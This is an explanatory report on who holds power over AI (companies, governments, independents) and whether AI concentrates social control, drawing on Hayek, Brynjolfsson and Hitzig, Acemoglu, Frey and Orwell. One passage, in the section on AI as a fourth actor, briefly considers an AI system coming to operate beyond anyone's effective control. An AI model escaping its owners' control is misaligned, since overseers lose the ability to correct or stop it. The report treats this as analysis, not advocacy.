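# Companies, governments and independents: who holds power over AI, and whether AI concentrates or disperses control over society

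## Three kinds of power-holder and two separate questions

Power over artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability to decide which AI systems exist, who may use them and for what. Companies and their investors pay for the machines and own most of the leading systems. Governments can forbid, permit, tax, buy and seize. Individuals, volunteer projects, small groups and civil-society organisations have less money and no police powers, but they can build on what others publish, expose faults, go to court, vote, and decline to use a product. People also disagree about a wider question, whether AI will gather control over society into fewer hands or spread it across more. This is separate from the question of who controls AI, and answering one does not settle the other. Earlier computers prompted the same dispute about control over society, and both sides now appeal to that history.

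### What there is to control

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from examples how to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. It stores what it has learned in its weights, a very long list of numbers that set how strongly its internal units influence one another. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and the hardware to run them has a working copy of the model.

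Developers produce the weights by training, in which they pass enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the program and an algorithm adjusts the weights in response to the program's errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, costs far less per answer than training, but the cost recurs with every answer. Training and inference both use compute, meaning processing capacity, most of it specialised chips in data centres.

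A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so which models qualify changes as new ones overtake them. Lawmakers need a more stable definition, and California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as a broadly adaptable model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). As compute gets cheaper, models that nobody would call leading will also cross this threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) places frontier models within the larger class of general-purpose AI, which is defined by the range of tasks a model can do rather than by its rank among current models.

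Companies that keep their weights private usually sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the company's machines. The company can refuse a request, raise the price or close the account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, alter it and keep it, whatever the developer later decides. An open-source model in the strict sense also comes with materials such as source code, training data and documentation, though people disagree about which parts the term requires.

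The qualification "enough hardware" matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent improvement to techniques applied after the main stage of training and to extra compute at the time of use, which lets a model work through many intermediate steps before it answers. Two owners of identical weights may therefore get very different use out of them, because one can afford the hardware for long runs or for ten thousand copies at once.

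### What power means

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. The definition therefore covers power based on military command, blackmail or a local monopoly. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt it for AI, defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. Control over society is the power to secure outcomes that affect other people.

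Philosophers distinguish power *over* someone from power *to* do something. The political scientist Robert Dahl held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Power *to* is closer to ability; Thomas Hobbes described it as a person's present means of obtaining some future good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), some theorists treat power *over* as a specific ability, that of imposing one's will, while others hold that the word "power" has two meanings.

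AI affects both. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) points out that image generators let people with little artistic skill make attractive pictures, which increases their "power to". An agency that uses AI to allocate visas or welfare payments exercises "power over" the applicants. Lazar measures such power by its degree (how much the power-holder can do to someone), its scope (how much of that person's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people the power-holder has it over). Slight influence over each person can add up to a great deal of power when many people are affected. Suppose ten million voters divide evenly between two candidates, and someone can make each voter half a percentage point more likely to back one of them. That candidate can expect 50,000 extra votes and the opponent 50,000 fewer, a margin of 100,000.

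In the broad sense, power concentrates when it moves into fewer hands and disperses when it moves into more. The political theorist Iris Marion Young objected to describing power this way. She argued that power is a relation between people, not something they possess in larger or smaller amounts, and that in modern industrial societies it can be widely dispersed while domination continues. Her objection has some force here. If ten thousand employers each use similar software to reject the same sort of applicant, no employer holds much power, but the applicant is no better off. Dispersing power therefore does not necessarily make people freer, though the number of power-holders still matters, because one employer with a monopoly of jobs would be harder to escape.

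### Three layers and their levers

This report divides power-holders into three layers. The market layer consists of companies and investors, the state layer of governments, and the independent layer of individuals, volunteer projects, small groups and civil society acting outside the command of companies and governments. These are working labels for kinds of leverage, and many people and organisations fit more than one. For example, an engineer may work for a chip company by day and maintain free software at night.

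| Layer | Levers over AI | How it acquires them | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Buying compute, hiring researchers, owning weights and data, setting prices and terms of access | Sales, investment, borrowing, assets from older businesses | Rivals, departing customers, investors who want a return, the law |
| State | Legislation, bans, export controls, taxes, subsidies, purchasing, seizure | Recognised legal authority, tax revenue, police and armed forces | Courts, elections, borders, dependence on lenders and on companies' technology |
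| Independent | Running and altering open-weight models, publishing code and research, testing systems, lawsuits, strikes, votes, refusal to use | Skill, spare time, donations, public trust, legal rights, other people's published work | Little money or compute, the difficulty of acting together, dependence on others' releases |

In the market layer, advantages in one business carry over to the next. Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) describes firms that use data and computing power they already own to get ahead in developing models, while smaller developers face high costs and limited access to proprietary resources. It suggests a rule of equal terms, under which a company that sells access to its model could not favour its own applications over a rival's.

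A company ordinarily cannot issue commands. For Weber, a monopolist who dictates the terms of exchange has power but not authority, as does a big bank that can force other banks into a cartel. The bank would acquire authority only if the other banks, under its supervision, obeyed its orders because they were orders, whatever their content. On this view, power in the market layer works through prices rather than the orders used in the state layer, and a customer who dislikes a price can go without.

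Weber added that the transitions are gradual, running from mere debt to debt slavery, and AI creates a new intermediate case. Lazar observes that when a model refuses a request under its owner's terms of service, the user loses that option and cannot appeal. Rules that the company adopted for safety then also govern its customers. For someone whose livelihood depends on the model, the freedom to go without it may be worth little.

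Governments have authority to command, but law and money limit it. Where authority rests on law, people obey an impersonal legal order, and they owe an official obedience only within the scope of the office. *The Third Artificial Intelligence* describes bond markets and capital flight as constraints on Western governments, and contrasts this with China, where Xi Jinping has at least partly subordinated technology founders to the ruling party's priorities. The boundary between company and government power therefore differs from country to country. It is also blurred, because governments subsidise domestic AI companies and buy surveillance and military systems from them.

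Much of the technical leverage that independents have depends on what others build. A volunteer who adapts an open-weight model did not pay for its training and cannot make the developer publish the next one. Votes and lawsuits work through institutions that the state runs. Still, some of the leverage independents have does not depend on budget. One researcher who finds a serious flaw in a widely used system can make a company of any size respond, and a copy of a model that someone has already downloaded is very hard to take back.

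### How ownership and influence come apart

One company could own the only AI model in the world and sell cheap access to a billion people. A tenant who could never afford a lawyer could use the model to contest an eviction, and a nurse in a remote clinic could use it to interpret a scan. Power over AI could hardly be more concentrated, since a single board would decide what the model does and for whom, but the power to do things would have spread to a billion people.

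Power over other people is harder to judge, because the landlord has a subscription too. If the landlord already had good lawyers, cheap legal advice mostly helps the tenant, so the tenant gains power. But if the landlord uses the model to screen applicants and file hundreds of evictions, the tenant may lose that gain. Who owns the model does not determine which of these happens.

The company could cut off the tenant, or the tenant's whole country, even if it never does. The theorist Steven Lukes came to define power as a capacity that may never be used. By that definition, the company holds a great deal of power over its subscribers even while it treats them well. Someone who counts only power in use would see only dispersal. Lukes's definition seems better for AI, though how much power the threat gives the company depends on what subscribers could fall back on. Losing access is an inconvenience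 if the nurse can still send the scan to a hospital, but an emergency if the hospital has dismissed its radiologists.

If the company in the example instead publishes its weights, power over AI disperses at once, but control over society need not. The Effective Altruism Forum post *a plausible ai economic scenario* describes a world in which individuals have their own access to superhuman models but still cannot compete with "superstar firms" that deploy AI at scale, much as anyone can open an online shop while most shoppers go to Amazon. Stead and Hobbs describe a government that combines AI with an existing security apparatus to repress its citizens, and a developer that makes its systems widely available but captures almost all the economic benefit. These scenarios show that wide access and concentrated control can coexist, but not how likely that is. Wide access also disperses the power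 to do harm. The AI Safety Book's *Distribution* stresses that the more people can use advanced AI, the more likely it is that someone will use it harmfully.

### Counting concentration

One standard measure for companies is the four-firm concentration ratio, the share of an industry's sales made by its four largest firms. If an imaginary AI industry had $200 billion of sales, and its four largest companies sold $70 billion, $40 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion, their combined $160 billion would give a ratio of 80 percent. *Still Insignificant* (2025), a report by the US technology-policy think tank ITIF, classes an industry as highly concentrated once its ratio reaches 80 percent. By that standard, 42 of 889 American industries, or about 4.7 percent, were highly concentrated.

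The ratio doesn't show how market share is divided among the four largest firms. Econlib's *Industrial Concentration* compares an industry of four equal firms with one whose firms have shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent. Both have a ratio of 100. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares, is 2,500 for the equal firms and 9,412 for the lopsided industry. The American census figures used in these calculations also appear only twice a decade and after a long delay, as the Federal Reserve (2023) notes, which is slow for an industry that changes by the month.

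The ratio also counts only sales, so it can miss free downloads of open-weight models, which are an important source of dispersal, and a company's internal use of its own model, which is an important source of concentration. And it bears only on who controls AI, so the company with a billion subscribers would score 100 whether its customers had become more or less powerful.

### AI systems as a fourth actor

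*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) identifies four actors instead of three. Its People, State and Enterprises correspond roughly to the independent, state and market layers, and the fourth actor is a subset of AI systems. The paper groups each university or charity with whichever actor funds it and holds it to account, so a state-funded laboratory may count as an extension of the State.

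The paper's claim is about function and does not attribute consciousness or personhood to machines. Courts came to treat corporations as actors because people had to bargain with them, sue them and plan around them, and nobody needed to believe that a corporation had a mind. By analogy, something is an actor when others must adapt their behaviour to its operations, treat its outputs as decisions that require a response, and cannot easily bypass it. For example, a fraud-detection system flags a customer and the bank freezes the account. A market is not an actor, however much it shapes behaviour, because it has no bounded operations and nobody can trace a particular decision to it.

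The framework then divides power into five kinds: economic (resources and incentives), epistemic (data and what counts as fact), narrative (how people interpret the facts), authoritative (an accepted right to command) and physical (force and the control of movement). Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that AI's present influence is mainly epistemic and narrative. These distinctions are useful even if one rejects the fourth actor, because an organisation can gain one kind of power without the others. For example, a company whose chatbot shapes what millions of people believe may be unable to coerce them.

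The paper also explains why people accept each actor's power. The legitimacy of states rests on constitutional order, that of enterprises on competition and contract, and that of people on participation. AI systems have only the legitimacy that users and institutions lend them by delegating judgement, and they can lose it suddenly. In 2020, for example, the British government used an algorithm to assign grades to school-leavers who couldn't sit their exams because of the pandemic. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after an outcry the government replaced it with teachers' assessments.

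But that episode is as much evidence against counting AI as a fourth actor as for it, since the government both installed the algorithm and removed it. Lazar proposes a stricter test, on which A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under the effective control of some other agent. The grading algorithm fails the last condition. Lazar thinks some AI systems pass, and gives chatbots built on large language models as fairly clear cases, though their owners' power to rewrite the rules makes this debatable. For the question of who controls AI, effective control is the better criterion, because the looser one can draw attention away from the people who chose the system and could switch it off. *The Third Artificial Intelligence* also supports focusing on the people and institutions that use AI. It draws on Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary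 of the Navy, who groups machines with bureaucracies and markets as artificial devices for processing information, and it concludes that the more immediate worry is how bureaucracies and markets will use the machines.

*The Digital Gorilla*, by Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, covers only liberal democracies with market economies. Its main addition is the possibility that an AI system could come to operate beyond anyone's effective control. The system's owner would then lose power over it without any government or volunteer gaining that power. Dividing power-holders into companies, governments and independents tends to hide this possibility, because it makes it seem that any power one group loses must go to another.

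## Economic theory: when better information moves decisions to the centre

An owner with full legal control of a business still leaves many decisions to other people, partly because they know things the owner does not. Economists use the term decision right for the recognised authority to decide how someone uses an asset or runs an organisation. One of the best-known arguments for spreading decision rights widely depends on the centre lacking knowledge that other people have. If AI gives the centre some of that knowledge, the argument gets weaker.

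### Scattered knowledge and limited minds

The argument grew out of a dispute about socialism. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that a society without private ownership of factories and machines would have no market prices for them, and therefore no rational way to decide how to use them. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board with enough information could direct an economy efficiently. Lange's board would set prices by trial and error, revising them whenever shortages or surpluses appeared.

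Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that every economy involves planning, and that the dispute is about whether one authority or many separate people should do it. He thought the more efficient system would be the one that makes fuller use of what people already know. Much of this knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper makes a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing about temporary opportunities. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central office, because they lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters for the decision. Hayek concluded that decisions that depend on such knowledge should be left to the "man on the spot".

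That person must also fit in with the rest of the economy, but prices let people coordinate with little information and without anyone surveying the whole. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, the price rises and users of tin economise without knowing which of the two happened.

Even if all this knowledge reached a central office, someone there would still have to think it through. In *Rationality, bounded* (2008), the economist Herbert Simon defines bounded rationality as choice that takes account of the decision-maker's limits of knowledge and computational capacity. His 1955 article, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, suggests that people may deliberately simplify their picture of a situation until they can compute an answer. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) separates the two limits by distinguishing where information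 is held from where computation happens. The information behind collective decisions is almost always scattered, while the computation can be anywhere from fully centralised to fully distributed. A faster computer at headquarters therefore eases Simon's limit on computation but may do nothing about Hayek's problem of scattered knowledge.

A recent simulation shows how easy it is to confuse the benefits of better information with the benefits of central control. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) analyses a program that compares a central planner with a simulated market in artificial economies of 150 sectors. The planner's average loss was about 0.10 and the market's about 0.31, where lower is better. But the program gives the planner a table of how much each industry needs from every other, which the market's firms do not use, and it leaves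 about 40 percent of sectors in a typical economy without any firm. Fernández Salguero states that the result does not show that planning is superior. Hayek complained in 1945 that economists who assume all the knowledge is in one place "assume the problem away", and his complaint largely applies here.

### Two managers and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what would happen if transformative AI relaxed both limits. By transformative AI they mean systems that can do all the cognitive work humans can. Their model has two local managers and a headquarters, as in a small café chain. It builds on the property-rights theory of the firm, which the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed. In that theory, contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee every contingency, and no contract can specify how much effort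 a manager should put into learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat. Ownership matters because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

The parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each party then puts in effort at its own expense. Finally, the cafés earn money and the parties bargain over how to split it. The model represents this bargaining with the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it would add if the three parties arrived one at a time in random order. A manager who owns her café can add something even when she arrives first, but a manager without a café adds nothing until headquarters is there. Ownership therefore affects what each party expects to earn from extra effort, and so how much effort it makes.

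The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which directing both cafés together raises the return on extra effort. If λ is 1.5, the same effort yields 50 percent more. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the return on her effort that a manager could get by running her café alone instead of with headquarters. It ranges from 0, where she can achieve nothing alone, to 1, where headquarters adds nothing.

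The arithmetic is short. Let v be the return on a little extra effort when one manager and headquarters run that manager's café. In half of the possible orders of arrival the manager comes before headquarters, and in one-sixth she comes second, just after it. In the remaining third she comes last, which is worth the same to her whoever owns the cafés, so it drops out of the comparison. If headquarters owns both cafés, her extra effort earns her λv/6. If she owns her own café, it earns her v/6 + αv/2. The first amount is larger when

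λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. So when the inequality holds, central ownership strengthens everyone's incentives and produces a larger total. With α at 0.2, the threshold is 1.6, so joint direction has to raise the return on effort by more than 60 percent.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's argument to the model. They suppose that a café is worthless to anyone who lacks the local knowledge needed to run it, and that this knowledge is inalienable, meaning the manager cannot transfer it. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, when it bargains with one manager the other café stands idle, because neither of them knows how to run it. The multiplier therefore no longer helps headquarters in that bargain. Giving each manager her own café gives her something to fall back on if talks fail and leaves headquarters' incentives unchanged, so local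 ownership is better however large λ is.

AI changes this result by making knowledge codifiable, so that someone can record it and move it elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention software that digitises old records, systems that learn experienced workers' habits from transcripts of their work, and patterns in data that no human could have listed. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a cruder system, a program of hand-written rules called an expert system, to tell its shops when to mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. The co-founder, Debbi Fields, described the result: "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan."

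Once knowledge can be transferred with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. Codification removes a reason for local ownership, but it does not by itself favour headquarters. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) presented a simpler version under the same title at a workshop, with one entrepreneur, one headquarters and no coordination multiplier. In that version, when knowledge is transferable, either party may be the best owner, depending on whose investment adds more. In the full model, the reason to prefer central ownership comes mainly from λ.

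### How much headquarters can take in

Simon's limit enters when the chain grows. Suppose that there are N managers and that headquarters can process only K of their cafés, so that joint direction improves only those K. If the managers are alike, central ownership is more efficient when

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)).

When there are two managers and both cafés are processed, this reduces to the earlier condition. The table shows the value λ has to exceed in several cases.

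| Managers (N) | Cafés headquarters can process (K) | Threshold if α = 0.2 | Threshold if α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.60 | 3.40 |
| 10 | 2 | 6.22 | 9.89 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.49 | 3.96 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.24 | 1.98 |

With ten managers and a headquarters that can handle only two cafés, joint direction would have to raise the return on effort more than sixfold to justify centralising, which seems implausible for cafés. If AI lets headquarters handle all ten, a gain of 25 percent is enough. Size then also stops being an obstacle. Adding managers lowers the threshold towards 1 + α, so a chain of ten is easier to centralise than a chain of two.

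Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that K is rising because AI models can read far more text at once, answer faster and find relevant records in very large stores. They do not estimate λ or α for any business. Their early evidence, retail cases like Mrs. Fields and statistics on rising industry concentration, is consistent with the model but does not test it.

### Where the model is fragile

Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary for centralisation to be efficient. If λ is 1.3 and the threshold is 1.6, for example, central ownership may still be efficient, because it also increases what headquarters invests, and that may outweigh the managers' weaker incentives.

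The model also forbids the managers to form a coalition with each other. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that hub-and-spoke arrangements cost less because they need fewer links. By their count, ten managers dealing directly with one another need 90 links, against ten if each deals only with headquarters. A hub can also punish a manager who breaks an agreement by cutting her off from the whole network. But if two café owners could team up and get the same multiplier without headquarters, reworking the bargaining gives a threshold of (1 + 2α)/(1 − α). At α = 0.2 the threshold rises only from 1.6 to 1.75, but at α = 0.5 it rises from 2.5 to 4. Cheap AI agents that negotiate and keep accounts would make such partnerships easier, so the ban on coalitions may become less realistic even as the rest of the model becomes more realistic.

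The model also assumes that nobody lies. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Kellogg Insight, 2008) explains a study by the economists Ricardo Alonso, Wouter Dessein and Niko Matouschek of a company whose two division managers each care more about their own division. As coordination becomes more important, headquarters gives less weight to each division's particular circumstances. The managers expect this and exaggerate those circumstances, so their reports to headquarters become less reliable. Their reports to each other become more reliable, because each manager now needs the other's decision to fit with their own. Decentralisation can therefore work better than centralisation even when coordination is very important. AI weakens this objection to centralisation wherever it can take data directly from tills and sensors instead of relying on managers' reports. But people who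 know what a system records can often change the data it receives.

The model also assumes that the parties choose ownership together to maximise their joint total. Real owners may centralise because they can, or because they want control for its own sake, even where λ is low. Efficient centralisation inside companies also need not concentrate control over society. If every independent café joined one of fifty competing chains, managers would lose discretion, but no single chain would control what people could eat or where they could work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat the political effect as a further step in the argument. Large firms can lobby more effectively, and firms that run search engines or chatbots can shape public debate. They add that AI may reduce people's incentive to acquire skills, which could weaken democracy. In their view, political harm depends less on centralisation itself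 than on whether the people in charge are accountable.

### Knowledge that travels outward

Hayek described two ways to bring knowledge and decisions together, and AI could help with either. One is to give a central authority everything people know. The other is to give individuals the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans to everyone else's.

This is the main point of the economist Avi Goldfarb's reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. He observes in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge is at headquarters, among people who understand marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. An AI with headquarters' skills could let a restaurant owner forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Online platforms such as Shopify already provide small sellers with payments, logistics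 and analysis, and the sellers still make their own business decisions.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that the logic can run in reverse, but they expect coordination to favour the centre where assets such as cafés depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb is in effect predicting that AI will raise α. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's formula, raising α from 0.2 to 0.8 in the ten-café chain, while letting headquarters process information from all ten cafés instead of two, still lowers the threshold from 6.22 to 1.98. The effect of a better-informed headquarters outweighs that of more capable managers in this example, but only if λ stays the same. If platforms provide most of the benefits of coordination to cafés that remain independent, joint ownership adds less, and the relevant λ could also fall below 1.98.

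A platform's owner may gain power over the sellers who come to rely on it. Goldfarb's case for dispersal depends on wide access to AI, which he thinks competing developers and open models would support. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted billion-dollar companies with a single employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list this among the signs of centralisation, presumably because one person would make every decision. Goldfarb thinks it could equally represent radical decentralisation, since individuals could compete with large corporations. The effect would depend more on how many such companies there were than on how large any one of them was.

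### What might keep decisions local

Some knowledge may be hard to codify. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention physical dexterity, reading faces, idiosyncratic tastes and the "long tail" of rare cases on which a system has little data. They expect this category to shrink as AI improves, and note that anyone who bases an argument on it is disputing their premise that AI will match human cognition.

Distance is a stronger reason for local control. Signals take time to travel, so a trading program benefits from sitting beside the exchange, and a rover on Mars has to act without waiting for Earth. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) describes a related trade-off, in which a broader synchronised picture of a network improves coordination but reaches the decision-maker later. When conditions change fast, a manager with a narrow but current view may do better than a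 headquarters with a broader picture that is out of date. This is close to Hayek's original point about adapting to change, and more computing power does not remove the trade-off. However, it would justify local control only of decisions that cannot wait, unlike the choice of a café's menu, which can wait a few seconds.

Law and people's preferences may matter more in practice. Governments can block mergers, restrict the pooling of personal data or require companies to let customers take their data elsewhere. Licensing rules may keep a human doctor or pilot responsible, and people may want a human judge to pass sentence even if a machine would do it just as well. Such limits come more from choices about power than from the nature of information, and they last only as long as voters and officials maintain them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also acknowledge that the shift to the centre may be uneven,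 since local decisions have an advantage in times of turbulence and innovation.

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) objects to centralisation even where AI could do the planner's calculations. His example is the famine that, by his figure, killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Acemoglu argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible, so the famine was not the result of a miscalculation. Better information at the centre would have made that policy more thorough. The Brynjolfsson–Hitzig model cannot represent such a case, because its headquarters shares the proceeds by an agreed rule and has no motive except the proceeds.

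Acemoglu is nearly as worried about companies. Markets disperse decisions only if the people in them draw on different information, and he can easily imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from the same model. He therefore reverses the usual reading of Hayek and argues that keeping decisions dispersed may require regulation, which Hayek's admirers have generally opposed.

A later model, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), supports part of this worry. In it, people form beliefs partly by listening to one another and partly by consulting an AI trained on their beliefs. If the AI updates quickly, it keeps taking in opinions it helped to create, which reinforces errors common in the majority group. Several AIs that each specialise in a community or topic avoid much of this, because a mistake in one does not spread to the rest. Replacing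 them with a single global AI makes beliefs less accurate on at least one subject, though it could make them more accurate on others.

### Discovery and the Soviet comparison

A headquarters can record what today's managers know, but someone must keep gathering the kind of knowledge Hayek described, such as what customers will want next year. In the Brynjolfsson–Hitzig model, managers have less reason to gather it if they no longer own anything and λ is modest. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model an extreme case in which AI advice that is accurate enough can discourage so much human effort that the general knowledge everyone shares eventually vanishes. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge itself, and that nobody has measured how much people cut back their effort.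 The first objection is serious, because AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) argues from history that discovery needs many independent attempts. He recalls that in the mid-twentieth century, Sputnik persuaded many observers that central planning might outperform markets. The American economist Paul Samuelson predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake that of the United States, and Lange suggested that computers could replace the market. Instead, the Soviet Union collapsed just as the computer revolution took off. It had plenty of scientists, and under Nikita Khrushchev it built a rival to Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, on the edge of Moscow. But Moscow officials directed all the work there, while engineers in California moved between start-ups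 that were trying different things at the same time.

Frey argues that whether central control works depends on the task. A central bureaucracy can do well at spreading technologies that already exist, because it knows what it is aiming for. When nobody knows which idea will work, planners have no benchmark for judging a factory or a laboratory, and it is better for many people to try different things. Japan is a useful second case because it was not a planned economy. Its private companies coordinated closely and refined Western products so well that by 1980 Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones. Frey thinks the same coordination then crowded out newcomers, and Japan fell behind when the advantage moved to software.

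Countries differ in many ways besides how they organise research, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of centralisation. Some of Frey's evidence about AI is also out of date. He cites large language models' scores of about 5 percent on the ARC reasoning test and says that they default to the consensus of their training data. Newer models do far better on tests of that kind, and their mathematical discoveries went beyond any existing consensus. But Frey's historical argument does not depend on those scores, and it is compatible with much of what Brynjolfsson and Hitzig claim. For example, a restaurant chain may gain from controlling ordering and staffing centrally, even if the next kind of restaurant comes from an outsider.

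A single company could set thousands of AI researchers to work on different approaches, an option Soviet planners never had. This would allow many attempts under one owner. Whether that would be enough depends on who decides which attempts continue. In Frey's account of Silicon Valley, an engineer whose employer rejected an idea could take it to another firm or start one. Inside a single company, the same managers or the same model would judge every project, and a good idea they rejected would need another owner with enough compute to try it.

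## Political theory: whether rulers and owners still need other people

In the model of the café chain, a manager earns something even without owning her café, because headquarters needs her effort. If AI could do everything she does, her share would fall to zero. Several writers on AI and politics apply the same reasoning to whole societies. Workers, soldiers, officials and taxpayers have leverage over rulers and owners who need them, and would lose it if AI replaced them.

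### Why rulers bargain

People use this leverage by withholding what rulers and owners need. Workers strike, taxpayers hide income, officials lose paperwork and soldiers refuse to fire. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) follows the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that governments became more responsive because they relied on their citizens. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff the secret police. A state that wanted motivated soldiers and skilled workers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

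Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that owners of capital have always needed labour, just as workers have needed capital, so a country's output and military strength have depended on its population. After the industrial revolution, advanced economies built welfare states to prevent socialist revolution. If AI and robots supplied the labour, elites would have an incentive to dismantle public education and none to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

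Economists often answer such fears with comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is worse at everything can still gain by specialising in what they do least badly. The principle does not guarantee a living wage. If an AI can translate a document for 50 cents' worth of electricity and hardware, a human translator may still find customers, but none will pay more than 50 cents for the same work. Carvalho adds that people who expect to lose to AI may stop learning skills, so human productivity could fall while AI improves. He presents all this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

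Rulers sometimes mistreat people they need, as Stalin did when he starved the peasants he depended on. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can act together to withhold what the ruler needs and can survive the response.

### Orwell's rule about weapons

An older form of the argument concerns weapons. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, two months after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, the novelist George Orwell asked how difficult the new weapon was to make. He proposed a general rule, with exceptions, that ages tend towards despotism when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. His examples of the first kind were tanks, battleships and bombers, and of the second, rifles, longbows and hand grenades. A simple weapon, he wrote, "gives claws to the weak" as long as nobody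 can counter it.

Orwell thought flintlock muskets, which almost any country could make, made the American and French revolutions possible. By his count, five states could wage large-scale war in 1939 and only three in 1945. He expected the atomic bomb to continue this trend, since only three or four countries had the industry to build one. He thought that if the bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, it might have ended the centralised police state, or returned the world to barbarism.

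The rule supports opposite conclusions about AI, because a model is expensive to train but cheap to copy. A frontier model resembles a battleship while its developer keeps the weights private, and becomes more like a rifle once anyone can download them. Even then, a government could run a million copies of a model against a citizen's one, which may be enough to counter the citizen's weapon.

Orwell's rule also leaves out the people who operate the weapons. Even the most expensive weapons of 1945 left rulers dependent on them, since a battleship needed many sailors, who could mutiny. Carvalho mentions the samurai, Japan's hereditary swordsmen, who were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. The samurai lost their leverage, but the government now needed the peasants. If machines replaced the peasants too, whoever controlled the machines would have the leverage.

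### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) begin with money instead of weapons. They imagine a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In their account, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting.

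A government that taxes wages collects more when its citizens are healthy and skilled, so it pays for schools, courts and roads. A rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil, has less reason to do so. If AI did nearly all the work, any government could come to resemble a rentier state, with its revenue coming from AI companies instead of oil. Drago and Laine suggest watching where public revenue comes from. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to work the wells and protect its rulers.

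Oil states vary too much for revenue to be the whole explanation. Drago and Laine themselves quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries had resource income of just over $8,000 per person, and a single autocrat had ruled each of them since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Oman's figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that most people there live in abject poverty, which appears in *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use.

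Eibl and Hertog argue that the difference arises because rulers who face a credible threat of revolt use welfare to buy support. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and autonomous drones would let a ruler detect and defeat a revolt, so both the threat and the taxes would disappear. They may be right, but their argument then depends more on automated policing than on where governments get their money.

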